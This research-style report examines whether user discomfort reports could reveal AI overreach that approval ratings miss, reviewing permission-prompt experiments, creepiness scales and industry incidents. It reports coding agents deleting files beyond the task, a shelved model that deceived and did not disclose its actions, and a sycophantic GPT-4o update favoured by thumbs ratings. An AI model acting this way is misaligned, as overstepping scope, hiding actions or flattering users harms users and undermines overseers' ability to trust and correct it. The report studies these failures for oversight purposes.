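# User Discomfort as a Training Signal for Detecting AI Overreach

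## Overreach, approval ratings and discomfort reports

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's approval. A user gives an answer a thumbs-up, or a paid rater picks the better of two answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what people liked. But people sometimes approve of conduct that goes beyond what they asked for or would accept. An assistant may do a job well but open a few private files along the way, and a user who is pleased with the job, or who never learns about the files, will still rate the assistant highly.

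Overreach is conduct by an AI system that goes beyond what the user asked for or what the norms of the situation allow. Approval ratings may be a poor way to find it. Developers could also collect the remarks people make when software unsettles them, such as that it felt creepy, that they did not expect it, or that it had no business doing what it did. They could use these remarks to look for overreach, and perhaps train on them as well.

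### Three kinds of overreach

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a trip. The assistant reads the user's bank activity to set a budget, phones the airport to confirm the flight, and decides which relative the user should visit. The plan is good, but the user didn't ask the assistant to do any of these three things.

Reading the bank activity is *data overreach*, which is reading, inferring or sharing information inappropriately. The phone call is *action overreach*, which is doing something the user did not ask for. Choosing the relative is *influence overreach*, which is making a decision or judgment that belongs to the user.

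The bank reading and the phone call come from an experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them. Besides the call and the bank reading, the assistant proposed to buy $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling, read private messages, and permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan distinguishes action overreach from data overreach. The script contains nothing like the choice of relative, and this report adds influence overreach to Yan's two categories.

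"What the user asked for" has to include actions that the task requires but the request doesn't mention. Getting someone to the airport involves finding out how long the journey takes, and Yan counts that lookup among the required actions. An action can also go against the user's preferences without being overreach. For example, the task in the script requires a $35 airport ride. Some users would want the assistant to check before spending the money, and an assistant that books the ride without checking ignores their preference but stays within the task. Yan therefore scores authorisation and preference separately.

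An action can also be overreach and still be approved, since participants approved many of the seven overreach actions when the assistant asked. Yan labels actions as overreach based on the original task, so later approval doesn't change the label. In ordinary life, an action that someone has just approved is often no longer overreach. But Yan's choice is useful for studying what approval fails to catch, because if approval cancelled overreach by definition, it could never miss any.

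Researchers who study coding agents, programs that write and run software on a developer's machine, have put the idea into symbols. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, write A for the set of actions that a prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An operation is "overeager" when

operation ∉ A, and the operation either changes something or reads something sensitive.

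In Qu and colleagues' leading example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent deletes the junk, but also a file holding the only copy of a set of live passwords and keys. It would still get full marks on a test of task completion, because it tidied the folder. Whether an agent oversteps depends heavily on how far it has to work out for itself what the user has consented to. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt contained a paragraph setting out the scope of the user's consent, and in 17.1% of them when Qu and colleagues removed only that paragraph. Ordinary users rarely write such a paragraph.

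Applied to the trip, this definition covers two of the three acts. The call has an effect in the world, and anyone would consider a bank account sensitive. The choice of relative meets neither condition, since it alters no record and opens no private file. Its only trace is a line in the itinerary, so an engineer could search a complete log of the assistant's operations and find nothing wrong. Someone has to read the itinerary and notice that the user didn't get to make that decision.

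### Assistants with access to real accounts

Consumer products now have the kind of access that the example assumes. OpenAI's Dots, a feature of ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for users who give them access to the relevant accounts. Forlini (2026) reported on 2 December, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI has extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and has launched them in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Much of their appeal is that they can act proactively, but this also means that the model must often judge where useful initiative stops.

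OpenAI has had trouble with this judgement. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Milwaukee Sun). One remark about one model cannot establish a trade-off, but it would not be very surprising if a model that did more of what users wanted also did more that they had not asked for.

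OpenAI was already monitoring whether its models stayed within their authorised scope. Its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra described that model as better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Internal tests, not user complaints, exposed the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, so the episode is evidence that overreach occurs in leading models, but it is not evidence either way about discomfort. According to the Milwaukee Sun, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not always accurately disclose its actions. This affects approval ratings because users cannot lower a rating over an action they don't know about, such as an undisclosed phone call.

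### How approval becomes training

An approval rating is a user's or rater's judgement of how good a response is. It is usually either a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, or a paired comparison, in which a rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. *Preference learning* is training a model on human judgements of which outputs are better.

People cannot rate every response that a model produces in training, so developers commonly build a stand-in for them. This is the *reward model*, a second model that takes a response and returns a number, r, predicting how well people would judge it. For paired comparisons the standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

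P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When A and B have equal scores, the probability is σ(0) = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

Let A be the trip plan with the budget drawn from the user's bank activity, and let B be a plan that leaves the budget blank and asks the user for a figure. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The reward model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose A, the plan that involved reading the bank account.

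The developer gets the scores by fitting the formula to many recorded choices. For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. Reducing the penalty for a B choice pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Once the scores fit the choices reasonably well, the developer has the assistant generate new responses, scores them with r, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If plans like A score higher, the assistant will produce more plans that, like A, include the bank reading.

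The score combines everything a rater cares about into one number, which can hide overreach. Suppose raters value the well-judged budget at 1.5 points and deduct half a point for reading the bank account. The net difference is 1, so the plan gets the same score as one that is one point better and involves no snooping. If raters see only the finished plan and don't know the bank account was read, they make no deduction, the difference becomes 1.5, and the share preferring A rises to about 82 in 100.

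The predictions also depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes no prediction, so a comparison can rank two plans without showing whether either is acceptable. If both plans drew on the user's bank activity, the rater still has to pick one, and that choice doesn't record any objection to reading that activity.

Ratings can still reflect overreach in principle. If raters saw two equally good plans and were told which one involved the bank account, many might well choose the other. But everyday ratings seldom come from such carefully matched pairs.

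### Discomfort reports

A discomfort report is a person's statement that something the system did felt creepy, surprising, intrusive or wrong. It concerns a specific action, whereas a thumbs-down covers the whole response and may mean only that a suggested hotel was too expensive. A person can therefore make a discomfort report about a response they otherwise liked. Reports don't always match feelings, since some users will feel uneasy without reporting it, and others will report unease mainly because a form invited them to.

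The word "discomfort" covers several reactions, and the trip shows how they come apart.

*Creepiness* is unease combined with uncertainty about what something is doing or intends. The user sees a budget that matches, almost to the dollar, what is left after this month's rent, and can't tell how the assistant got it. A note explaining that the figure came from recent transactions would remove the uncertainty and perhaps the creepiness, even though the assistant would still have read the transactions.

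*Surprise* requires only a mismatch between what happened and what the person expected. It can be pleasant, as when a user is startled to learn that the assistant phoned the airport but glad that it did. It also fades with repetition, so by the tenth trip the call no longer surprises the user, even though they have never asked for it.

*Intrusiveness* is the sense that a system has entered a matter where it was not wanted. Users can feel this even when they understand what the system did. For example, a user might find that the assistant has chosen a visit to an aunt and left out a sister, and think that the choice was none of its business.

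*Regret* comes later, once the person has had time to reflect or to see how things turned out. The same user may have accepted the itinerary without a thought and minded only when the sister found out. Regret is better informed than the other reactions, but it also depends on luck, because an identical decision that happens to offend nobody leaves nothing to regret. Yan ended the experiment with roughly this kind of question, showing participants each action that had run and asking them to choose "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Sessions averaged about eleven minutes and touched no real accounts, so the answers would reflect second thoughts more than regret over consequences.

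These differences affect how a developer can respond to a report. The right response to "creepy" may be a clearer explanation, while for "intrusive" it is for the assistant to stay out. A single box marked "this made me uncomfortable" would not distinguish the two.

### What a discomfort report would have to add

Discomfort reports help a developer detect overreach only if they add information about whether a norm was broken once the approval rating is known. If N is a broken norm, R is the rating and D is the presence or absence of a report, then P(N | R, D) must differ from P(N | R). A correlation between discomfort and overreach does not guarantee this. If the only people who reported discomfort were those who had already given a thumbs-down, the reports might correlate well with overreach without giving the developer any new information.

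Suppose that 1,000 trip plans all received a thumbs-up and that the assistant overreached in 100 of them. A developer who knows only the ratings and picks a plan at random has a 10% chance of finding overreach. Now suppose that users reported discomfort about 40 of those 100 plans and about 90 of the other 900. The assistant overreached in 40 of the 130 plans with a report (31%) and in 60 of the 870 without one (7%). The reports therefore help the developer find overreach, even though most of them are wrong. There were 90 *false alarms*, reports where there was no overreach, and 60 *misses*, cases of overreach that drew no report. If users had instead reported discomfort about 10 of the 100 plans and 90 of the 900, the chance of overreach would have been 10% with or without a report, and the reports would not have helped.

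The calculation assumes that someone can identify the 100 plans that broke a norm, and using the ratings or the reports to identify them would make the test circular. Yan's standard, whether the action went beyond the assigned task, is one independent measure. Another is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of its context. The two measures can give different results. If the user had told the assistant to search a cousin's private messages for hints about where to stay, reading them would be within the task, but the cousin could still object.

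## What approval ratings miss

The best-known case of approval ratings misleading an AI developer is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Research on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and on permission prompts is more systematic, and its findings are more mixed.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Flattery alone isn't overreach, because a compliment decides nothing for the user, but pressing someone to act on an impulse comes closer to influence overreach.

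OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects which answers score best. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

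A small calculation illustrates how that can happen. Let w be the weight on the thumbs signal and 1 − w the weight on the main one. Suppose a flattering answer scores two points higher than a frank answer on the thumbs signal, and one point lower on the main signal. The flattering answer's overall lead is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the flattering answer's lead from −0.4 to +0.2, so training switches from favouring the frank answer to favouring the flattering one, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

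OpenAI tested the new version before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company tracks their thumbs ratings, their choices between responses and how much they use the product. These users seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

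But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. If users like flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, which then looks like an improvement in a test that counts those ratings.

The only warning came from experienced model designers at OpenAI, who talk to each candidate model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Complaints began right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the example of a user who jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe", which the model said had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block launches based on qualitative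 signals of this kind, even when the metrics look good.

Accounts differ on how much the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A specific complaint is more useful because a manager who hears that a model flatters people can order a test for flattery, instead of having to weigh a vague impression that it feels off against good numbers. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

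As evidence for collecting discomfort reports from users, the episode is fairly weak. The people who felt uneasy before the launch were professionals who knew OpenAI's written standards for its models. It is also a single case, and it became famous because the launch went wrong. How seriously to take a tester's unease depends on a ratio:

P(unease | flawed model) / P(unease | sound model)

If testers felt uneasy about nine in ten flawed models and eight in ten sound ones, unease would be only about 1.1 times as likely with a flawed model, so it would be almost no evidence of a flaw. If they felt uneasy about only one in ten sound models, unease would be nine times as likely with a flawed one, and a developer would have good reason to stop and investigate. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but nobody has published how often testers felt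 uneasy about models that turned out to be sound.

The testers may also have missed sycophancy in an earlier version. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Either the testers had not objected to that version or OpenAI had released it despite their objections.

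Ordinary users complained after the April launch, but those who did were OpenAI's most vocal users and may have had little in common with the people in the A/B test. Users' discomfort also didn't consistently show which model was safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August, some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

### Highly rated conversations

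Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs or taking over the user's judgements and decisions, which they call *disempowerment potential*. They measured three forms of it:

- *Reality distortion potential* arises when the assistant could lead someone to believe false things, for example by confirming that the government is watching them.
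- *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when someone leaves moral verdicts to the assistant, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when the assistant largely takes over personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

The word "potential" is there because a transcript rarely reveals what a person really values or what they went on to do.

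One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On conversations that people had also graded, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human grade. That is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate. Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

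Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across topics, so kinder ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations containing signs that this potential had been realized. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted on the assistant's words or moral judgements often regretted it and gave ratings well below average.

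The contrast comes partly from how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. They recognised misguided actions largely by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and users who write that are likely to give a thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them, such as "you've opened my eyes", which a user is likely to write when pleased. A user who sent a message Claude had written and was quietly unhappy about it would appear in neither group.

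Discomfort reports may not capture much that approval ratings miss. When users expressed regret, their ratings already reflected it, so a separate report might have added little. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, and presumably would not have reported discomfort either. The reports could add more when someone likes a conversation and rates it highly, then regrets it a week later. Transcripts seldom capture this because few people return to an old conversation to say so.

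Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may reflect help that had nothing to do with the disempowering part. Nor could Sharma and colleagues find out how the same user would have rated a different answer. A user who gave a thumbs-up to "you must leave him" might have liked at least as much an equally warm answer that left the decision to them. The ratings therefore show that disempowerment potential did not put users off, but not that users approved because of it.

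Thumbs ratings are also only one input to training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would favour disempowering answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 candidate prompts, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 responses to each prompt, and another model labelled each response as disempowering or not. The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N responses and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high preference-model scores.

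Suppose half the possible responses to a prompt are disempowering, and a preference model selects the highest-rated of four sampled responses. A model that always rated disempowering responses lowest would select one only if all four were disempowering, which happens 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. A model that always rated them highest would select one about 94% of the time, and a model whose ratings were unrelated to disempowerment would do so 50% of the time, however many responses were sampled. Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, behaved much like the third model, and selecting its highest-rated responses did not change the rate of disempowerment much.

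This result is milder than one would expect from the thumbs ratings. The preference model neither encouraged the assistant to take over people's decisions nor discouraged it from doing so. However, the labels were noisy and sometimes differed between answers that seemed equivalent, which could have hidden a small preference in either direction. The prompts were also deliberately unrepresentative of normal use.

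### Permission prompts

Users who rate a finished conversation may not know everything the assistant did. That can't explain the results of Yan's experiment, because the simulated assistant described its actions in plain language and often asked for permission before taking them. Of the 113 participants, 34 had to allow or deny all 18 actions. Another 44 had a model that allowed eight actions and asked them about the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 set rules in advance, telling the assistant whether to go ahead automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

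| Permission design in Yan's experiment | Overreach actions blocked | Overreach actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 59.6% | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model screens actions and asks about some | 53.9% | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| User writes rules in advance | 39.6% | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People who had thought about their limits in advance blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided on every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. Their 14.5-point gap with the model-screened group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

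The rules did little because participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140, leaving the decision for later. The 35 participants each faced seven overreach actions, or 245 in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "automatic" rules let 15 through, which left 199 for the assistant to ask about. Participants refused 66 of those and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

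Selection probably explains part of the high approval rate in this group. Participants with a "never" rule for an action got no prompt about it, so those who did get one were likely more permissive. But selection cannot explain the low blocking rate, which also counts automatic blocks. The number of prompts does not explain it either, since the rule-writers received 10.9 on average and the people who decided on everything received 18. Yan's data are not enough to determine why the rule-writers said yes more often. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

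Approval rates varied widely by action. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of those asked let the assistant phone the airport, while 21% to 48% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Before the simulated day began, participants had said how an assistant should handle similar situations. When the rule-writers later received prompts about 56 overreach actions of a kind to which they had answered "never", they approved 24 of them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups.

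Users answer a permission prompt before they see the result, often with a task waiting, so they can approve an action and then dislike what it does. This makes an approval different from a good rating. But a developer with a large log of these decisions could easily treat it as a record of what users want, and almost every entry would be an approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

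These rates alone are a poor measure of overreach, because most commands are routine. If 3% of prompts concerned something improper, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 97% of prompts. A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the share fell as sessions grew longer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

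Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to overreach, such as a poor choice of method. But the figure suggests that people who click through individual commands will still object when asked about something they have an opinion on.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners examined an agent's work depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

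### Do users simply want to delegate?

Much of this evidence may instead show that people like handing things over. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People often defer to doctors and lawyers, and few would say they are diminished by it. In the conversations where Claude passed moral judgement, users had nearly always asked it to. If a woman asks an assistant to write a message to her brother, likes it and sends it, an outsider who calls this overreach is overruling her about her own family. On this view, the high ratings are accurate and there is no overreach for discomfort reports to detect.

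Experienced users' behaviour gives this view some support. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures on Claude Code use. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong, and did not seem to have stopped paying attention.

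The desire to delegate probably explains why nearly everyone in Yan's experiment let the assistant phone the airport. It may also explain some of the approvals from people who had earlier answered "never", since a general question about private messages can seem more alarming than a specific request with a reason. It explains much less well why people approved the dangerous commands, which hardly anyone would want to run on their own machine, or why users sent a message that Claude had written and told it afterwards "it wasn't me".

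A thumbs-up or a click on "allow" looks the same whether the person wanted the action, did not think about it or did not know what it involved. To separate these cases, a researcher would need to tell people exactly what the assistant had done, ask them about it again and compare their answers with an independent judgement of whether the action was overreach. Yan's experiment came close by ending with a question about the actions that had gone ahead, but Yan reported the approvals and not the answers.

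## Choosing the question to ask users

Yan's closing question let people say that an action was not what they wanted, but not whether it felt creepy, surprising or intrusive. Researchers in human-computer interaction have written questionnaires that separate these reactions. Most are about gadgets, robots or customer-service chatbots, so a developer would have to adapt them to ask about a single time an AI looked at a user's bank account.

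### The Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale

In *Creepy Technology* (2021), Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues set out to measure how creepy a device seems when someone first encounters it. They drew up 61 candidate statements based on earlier research, ten focus groups and expert advice. They then showed 209 online workers a picture and short description of one of four research prototypes, such as a circuit worn on the skin or a remotely operated bottom wiper. The workers rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

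Factor analysis, a technique for finding statements whose answers rise and fall together, reduced the list to eight statements in three groups. *Implied malice* is the impression that the designers had bad intentions. *Undesirability* is the sense that the device is odd or out of place. *Unpredictability* is not knowing what the device is for or what it will do. People's answers within each group were fairly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers agree more closely, was 0.83, 0.75 and 0.80 for the three groups and 0.74 for the whole scale. The same structure fitted the answers of a second sample of 100 people. Another 20 people rated one gadget twice, at least two weeks apart, and their scores agreed well (0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.91).

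Implied malice has only two statements, so Woźniak and colleagues multiply their sum by 1.5 to give each group equal weight. Two other statements are favourable to the device, and the scorer reverses them by subtracting the answer from 8. The full score is

1.5 × (Q1 + Q2) + (Q3 + Q4 + Q5) + ((8 − Q6) + Q7 + (8 − Q8))

It runs from 9 to 63, and higher scores mean creepier.

Suppose a user of the trip assistant has just worked out that the budget came from their bank transactions. They think this was fairly unethical, but the app looks ordinary and they know what it is for. They might answer like this:

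| Statement (shortened) | Group | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1. The designer had immoral intentions | Implied malice | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q2. The design is unethical | Implied malice | 5 | 7.5 |
| Q3. People would laugh at me for using it in public | Undesirability | 1 | 1 |
| Q4. I would feel uneasy wearing it in public | Undesirability | 2 | 2 |
| Q5. It looks bizarre | Undesirability | 2 | 2 |
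| Q6. It looks as expected | Unpredictability | 5 | 3 |
| Q7. I don't know what its purpose is | Unpredictability | 1 | 1 |
| Q8. It has a clear purpose | Unpredictability | 7 | 1 |

The groups come to 12, 5 and 5, for a total of 22. For comparison, Woźniak and colleagues showed each person in their second sample one of two videos of someone logging in to a computer. The average score was 22.2 when the person in the video typed a password and 35.1 when they wore a headset that read their brain waves. An assistant that went through someone's bank account would therefore look about as creepy as typing a password.

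The user's objection does appear in the implied malice score, which is 12, above the headset's average of 9.7. Adding in the scores from the other groups hides it. Even a user who strongly agreed with both malice statements, and gave the least creepy answer to the other six, would score only 27 in total. More than half of the gap between the keyboard and the headset came from undesirability, and a phone app will seldom look bizarre or make anyone laugh. A developer using this scale on an assistant would do better to report the three groups separately.

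Turner, Bowen and colleagues had a similar problem in *Applying the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale to Social Robots*. The five authors each scored six commercial robots from photographs, web pages and advertising videos, then ranked them by how creepy they personally found them. For four of the five, this ranking differed significantly from the order of their scores. They also had to guess what the scale meant by "wearing" a robot. ElliQ, a companion for older people, had the highest average score (32.5). The evaluators worried about where its users' personal data went, but no statement in the scale mentions data. This was a small test, but it suggests that the scale can miss improper handling of information when a product looks harmless.

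### Creepiness and approval

A creepiness score adds information to approval ratings only if it measures more than dislike. To test this, Woźniak and colleagues also asked people standard questions about accepting new technology. The table gives the correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two scores don't tend to rise or fall together.

| Correlation with | Whole creepiness scale | Implied malice only |
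|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Attitude towards the technology | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Intention to use it | −0.42 | −0.24 |

People who found a login method creepier liked it somewhat less and were less inclined to use it, but they did not consider it any less useful. Creepiness shared about 14% of its variation with attitude and 18% with intention to use (the squared correlations). Most of the variation in creepiness was therefore not explained by how much people liked the method, although some of the rest is noise.

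The positive figure for implied malice means that people who suspected the designers' motives were slightly more likely to call the system useful, which fits the case of a helpful assistant that oversteps. But it is one modest correlation among many and could be a fluke. With about 100 respondents, even the 0.03 figure is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.17 to 0.23.

These figures cannot show that creepiness detects overreach. The respondents had only watched a short video of someone logging in with a keyboard or a headset, and neither device did anything else. The correlations are also based on different people's views of two products, while a developer needs to compare several actions by one assistant. A low correlation with approval isn't enough either, because a measure unrelated to overreach could also have one.

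Later work with AI systems found more overlap. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same creepiness scale with 225 people who had seen either a self-driving car or an AI travel agent. Creepiness correlated at −0.54 with feeling that the system's actions and results matched what the person wanted, and at −0.45 with feeling that it understood them. But the poor version of the travel agent planned a trip to London, Ontario, instead of London, England, and ignored a request to keep costs down. These failures show incompetence rather than overreach, so some of the creepiness scores may reflect annoyance at a bad plan. Hegemann and colleagues also point out that an agent can keep pursuing outcomes its user would reject without ever seeming creepy. Influence overreach could easily take this form, since an itinerary that leaves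 out the user's sister doesn't seem creepy.

The overlap was greatest for a scale designed for voice assistants. *Creepy Assistant* (Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues, 2023) uses seven statements, each scored from 1 to 7. Several come closer to overreach than anything in the older scale, because they concern whether the assistant collects too much data, acts against the user's interests, leaves the user little control or ignores social norms. Answers were highly consistent (alpha 0.90). But in two experiments, total scores correlated at about −0.77 and −0.78 with a usability questionnaire that includes overall satisfaction, so the two shared about 60% of their variation.

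Part of this overlap comes from the scale itself, whose seventh statement is that the assistant doesn't offer enough benefit to justify using it. The videos also contributed, because participants saw either an ordinary assistant or one that whispered at odd moments and corrected itself, and the odd one was worse to use as well as creepier. In the second experiment, average agreement with the overall satisfaction statement was 5.7 for the ordinary assistant and 3.8 for the odd one. A fairer test would use an assistant that did its job perfectly but also overstepped.

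The voice-assistant scale separated the two videos more clearly than the older scale did. In the second experiment, its averages were 22.1 and 36.7, a gap of 35% of the possible range. The older scale's averages for each statement imply totals of about 26 and 33, a gap of 13% of its range. However, Phinnemore and colleagues had written the videos to touch on each of their scale's seven statements. Their scale also worked poorly with people who had never used a voice assistant, because those people found even the ordinary one rather creepy.

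### Rating a situation

Both of these scales measure how creepy a product is, while the scale in Langer and König's (2018) *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* measures how creepy a situation is. They showed people a video in which a computer freezes and its owner starts texting a friend for help. Before the owner sends the message, a stranger calls, describes the fault and offers to fix it. Some viewers thought it was a hacking attack, while others described it as a customer support call.

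Five of the scale's ten statements measure *emotional creepiness*, such as feeling queasy or threatened, and five measure *creepy ambiguity*, such as not knowing how to judge what is going on. The two halves are related but distinct, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. In a study of 153 people, those who found the episode more transparent reported less ambiguity (−0.34), but the link with emotional creepiness was weak and statistically unreliable (−0.14). If this held for the trip assistant, a note explaining where the budget came from might clear up the user's confusion but leave much of their unease. The study did not vary how much people were told, so its evidence for this is only suggestive.

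Langer and König also tested the scale on the street. A man or a woman approached 128 passers-by, either in the afternoon or late in the evening, and asked them to rate the encounter on the questionnaire. Scores were higher at night on average. Women approached by the man averaged 2.4 by day and 3.3 at night on a seven-point scale, but women approached by the woman scored about 2.5 at both times. The experimenters followed the same script throughout, so a discomfort score can change a good deal while the conduct stays the same.

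One of the statements that Langer and König discarded, "I did not know if how I was being treated was OK", would have been especially useful for finding overreach. They dropped it because the answers were related to both halves of the scale. That makes sense when the aim is to measure two distinct feelings, but a developer looking for broken norms might want to put the statement back.

### Surprise, intrusion and appropriateness

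Surprise is easier to ask about than creepiness. Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) used four statements in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* to measure *expectancy violation*, or how far behaviour departs from what a person expected. Three describe the AI's behaviour as expected, typical or in line with the person's beliefs about such systems, and are reverse-scored. The fourth describes it as surprising.

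In one of their experiments, 387 people read a chat about a late parcel and imagined they were the customer. For about half of them, the AI representative first made small talk about the flu. The small talk raised the expectancy-violation score from 2.57 to 4.04 out of 7 and lowered satisfaction from 5.90 to 5.27. In standard deviations, the effect on expectancy violation was more than twice as large as the effect on satisfaction (1.24 compared with 0.47). A company that measured only satisfaction would have seen that its customers were still fairly happy.

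This suggests that surprise may reveal something ratings don't. But small talk about the flu is harmless, so the experiment shows only that the statements are sensitive to unusual behaviour. They also don't separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

Intrusiveness is closer to what a developer wants to know. The idea is familiar from advertising, where an advert is intrusive if it interrupts what the viewer was doing. *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026) applies it to a robot helper, using four statements about whether the robot invaded the person's space, interrupted unnecessarily, respected their autonomy and intervened at bad moments. If "space" were changed to "private files", the statements would cover all three kinds of overreach. However, the researchers adapted them for that one experiment, so they have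 not had the testing that the creepiness scales have.

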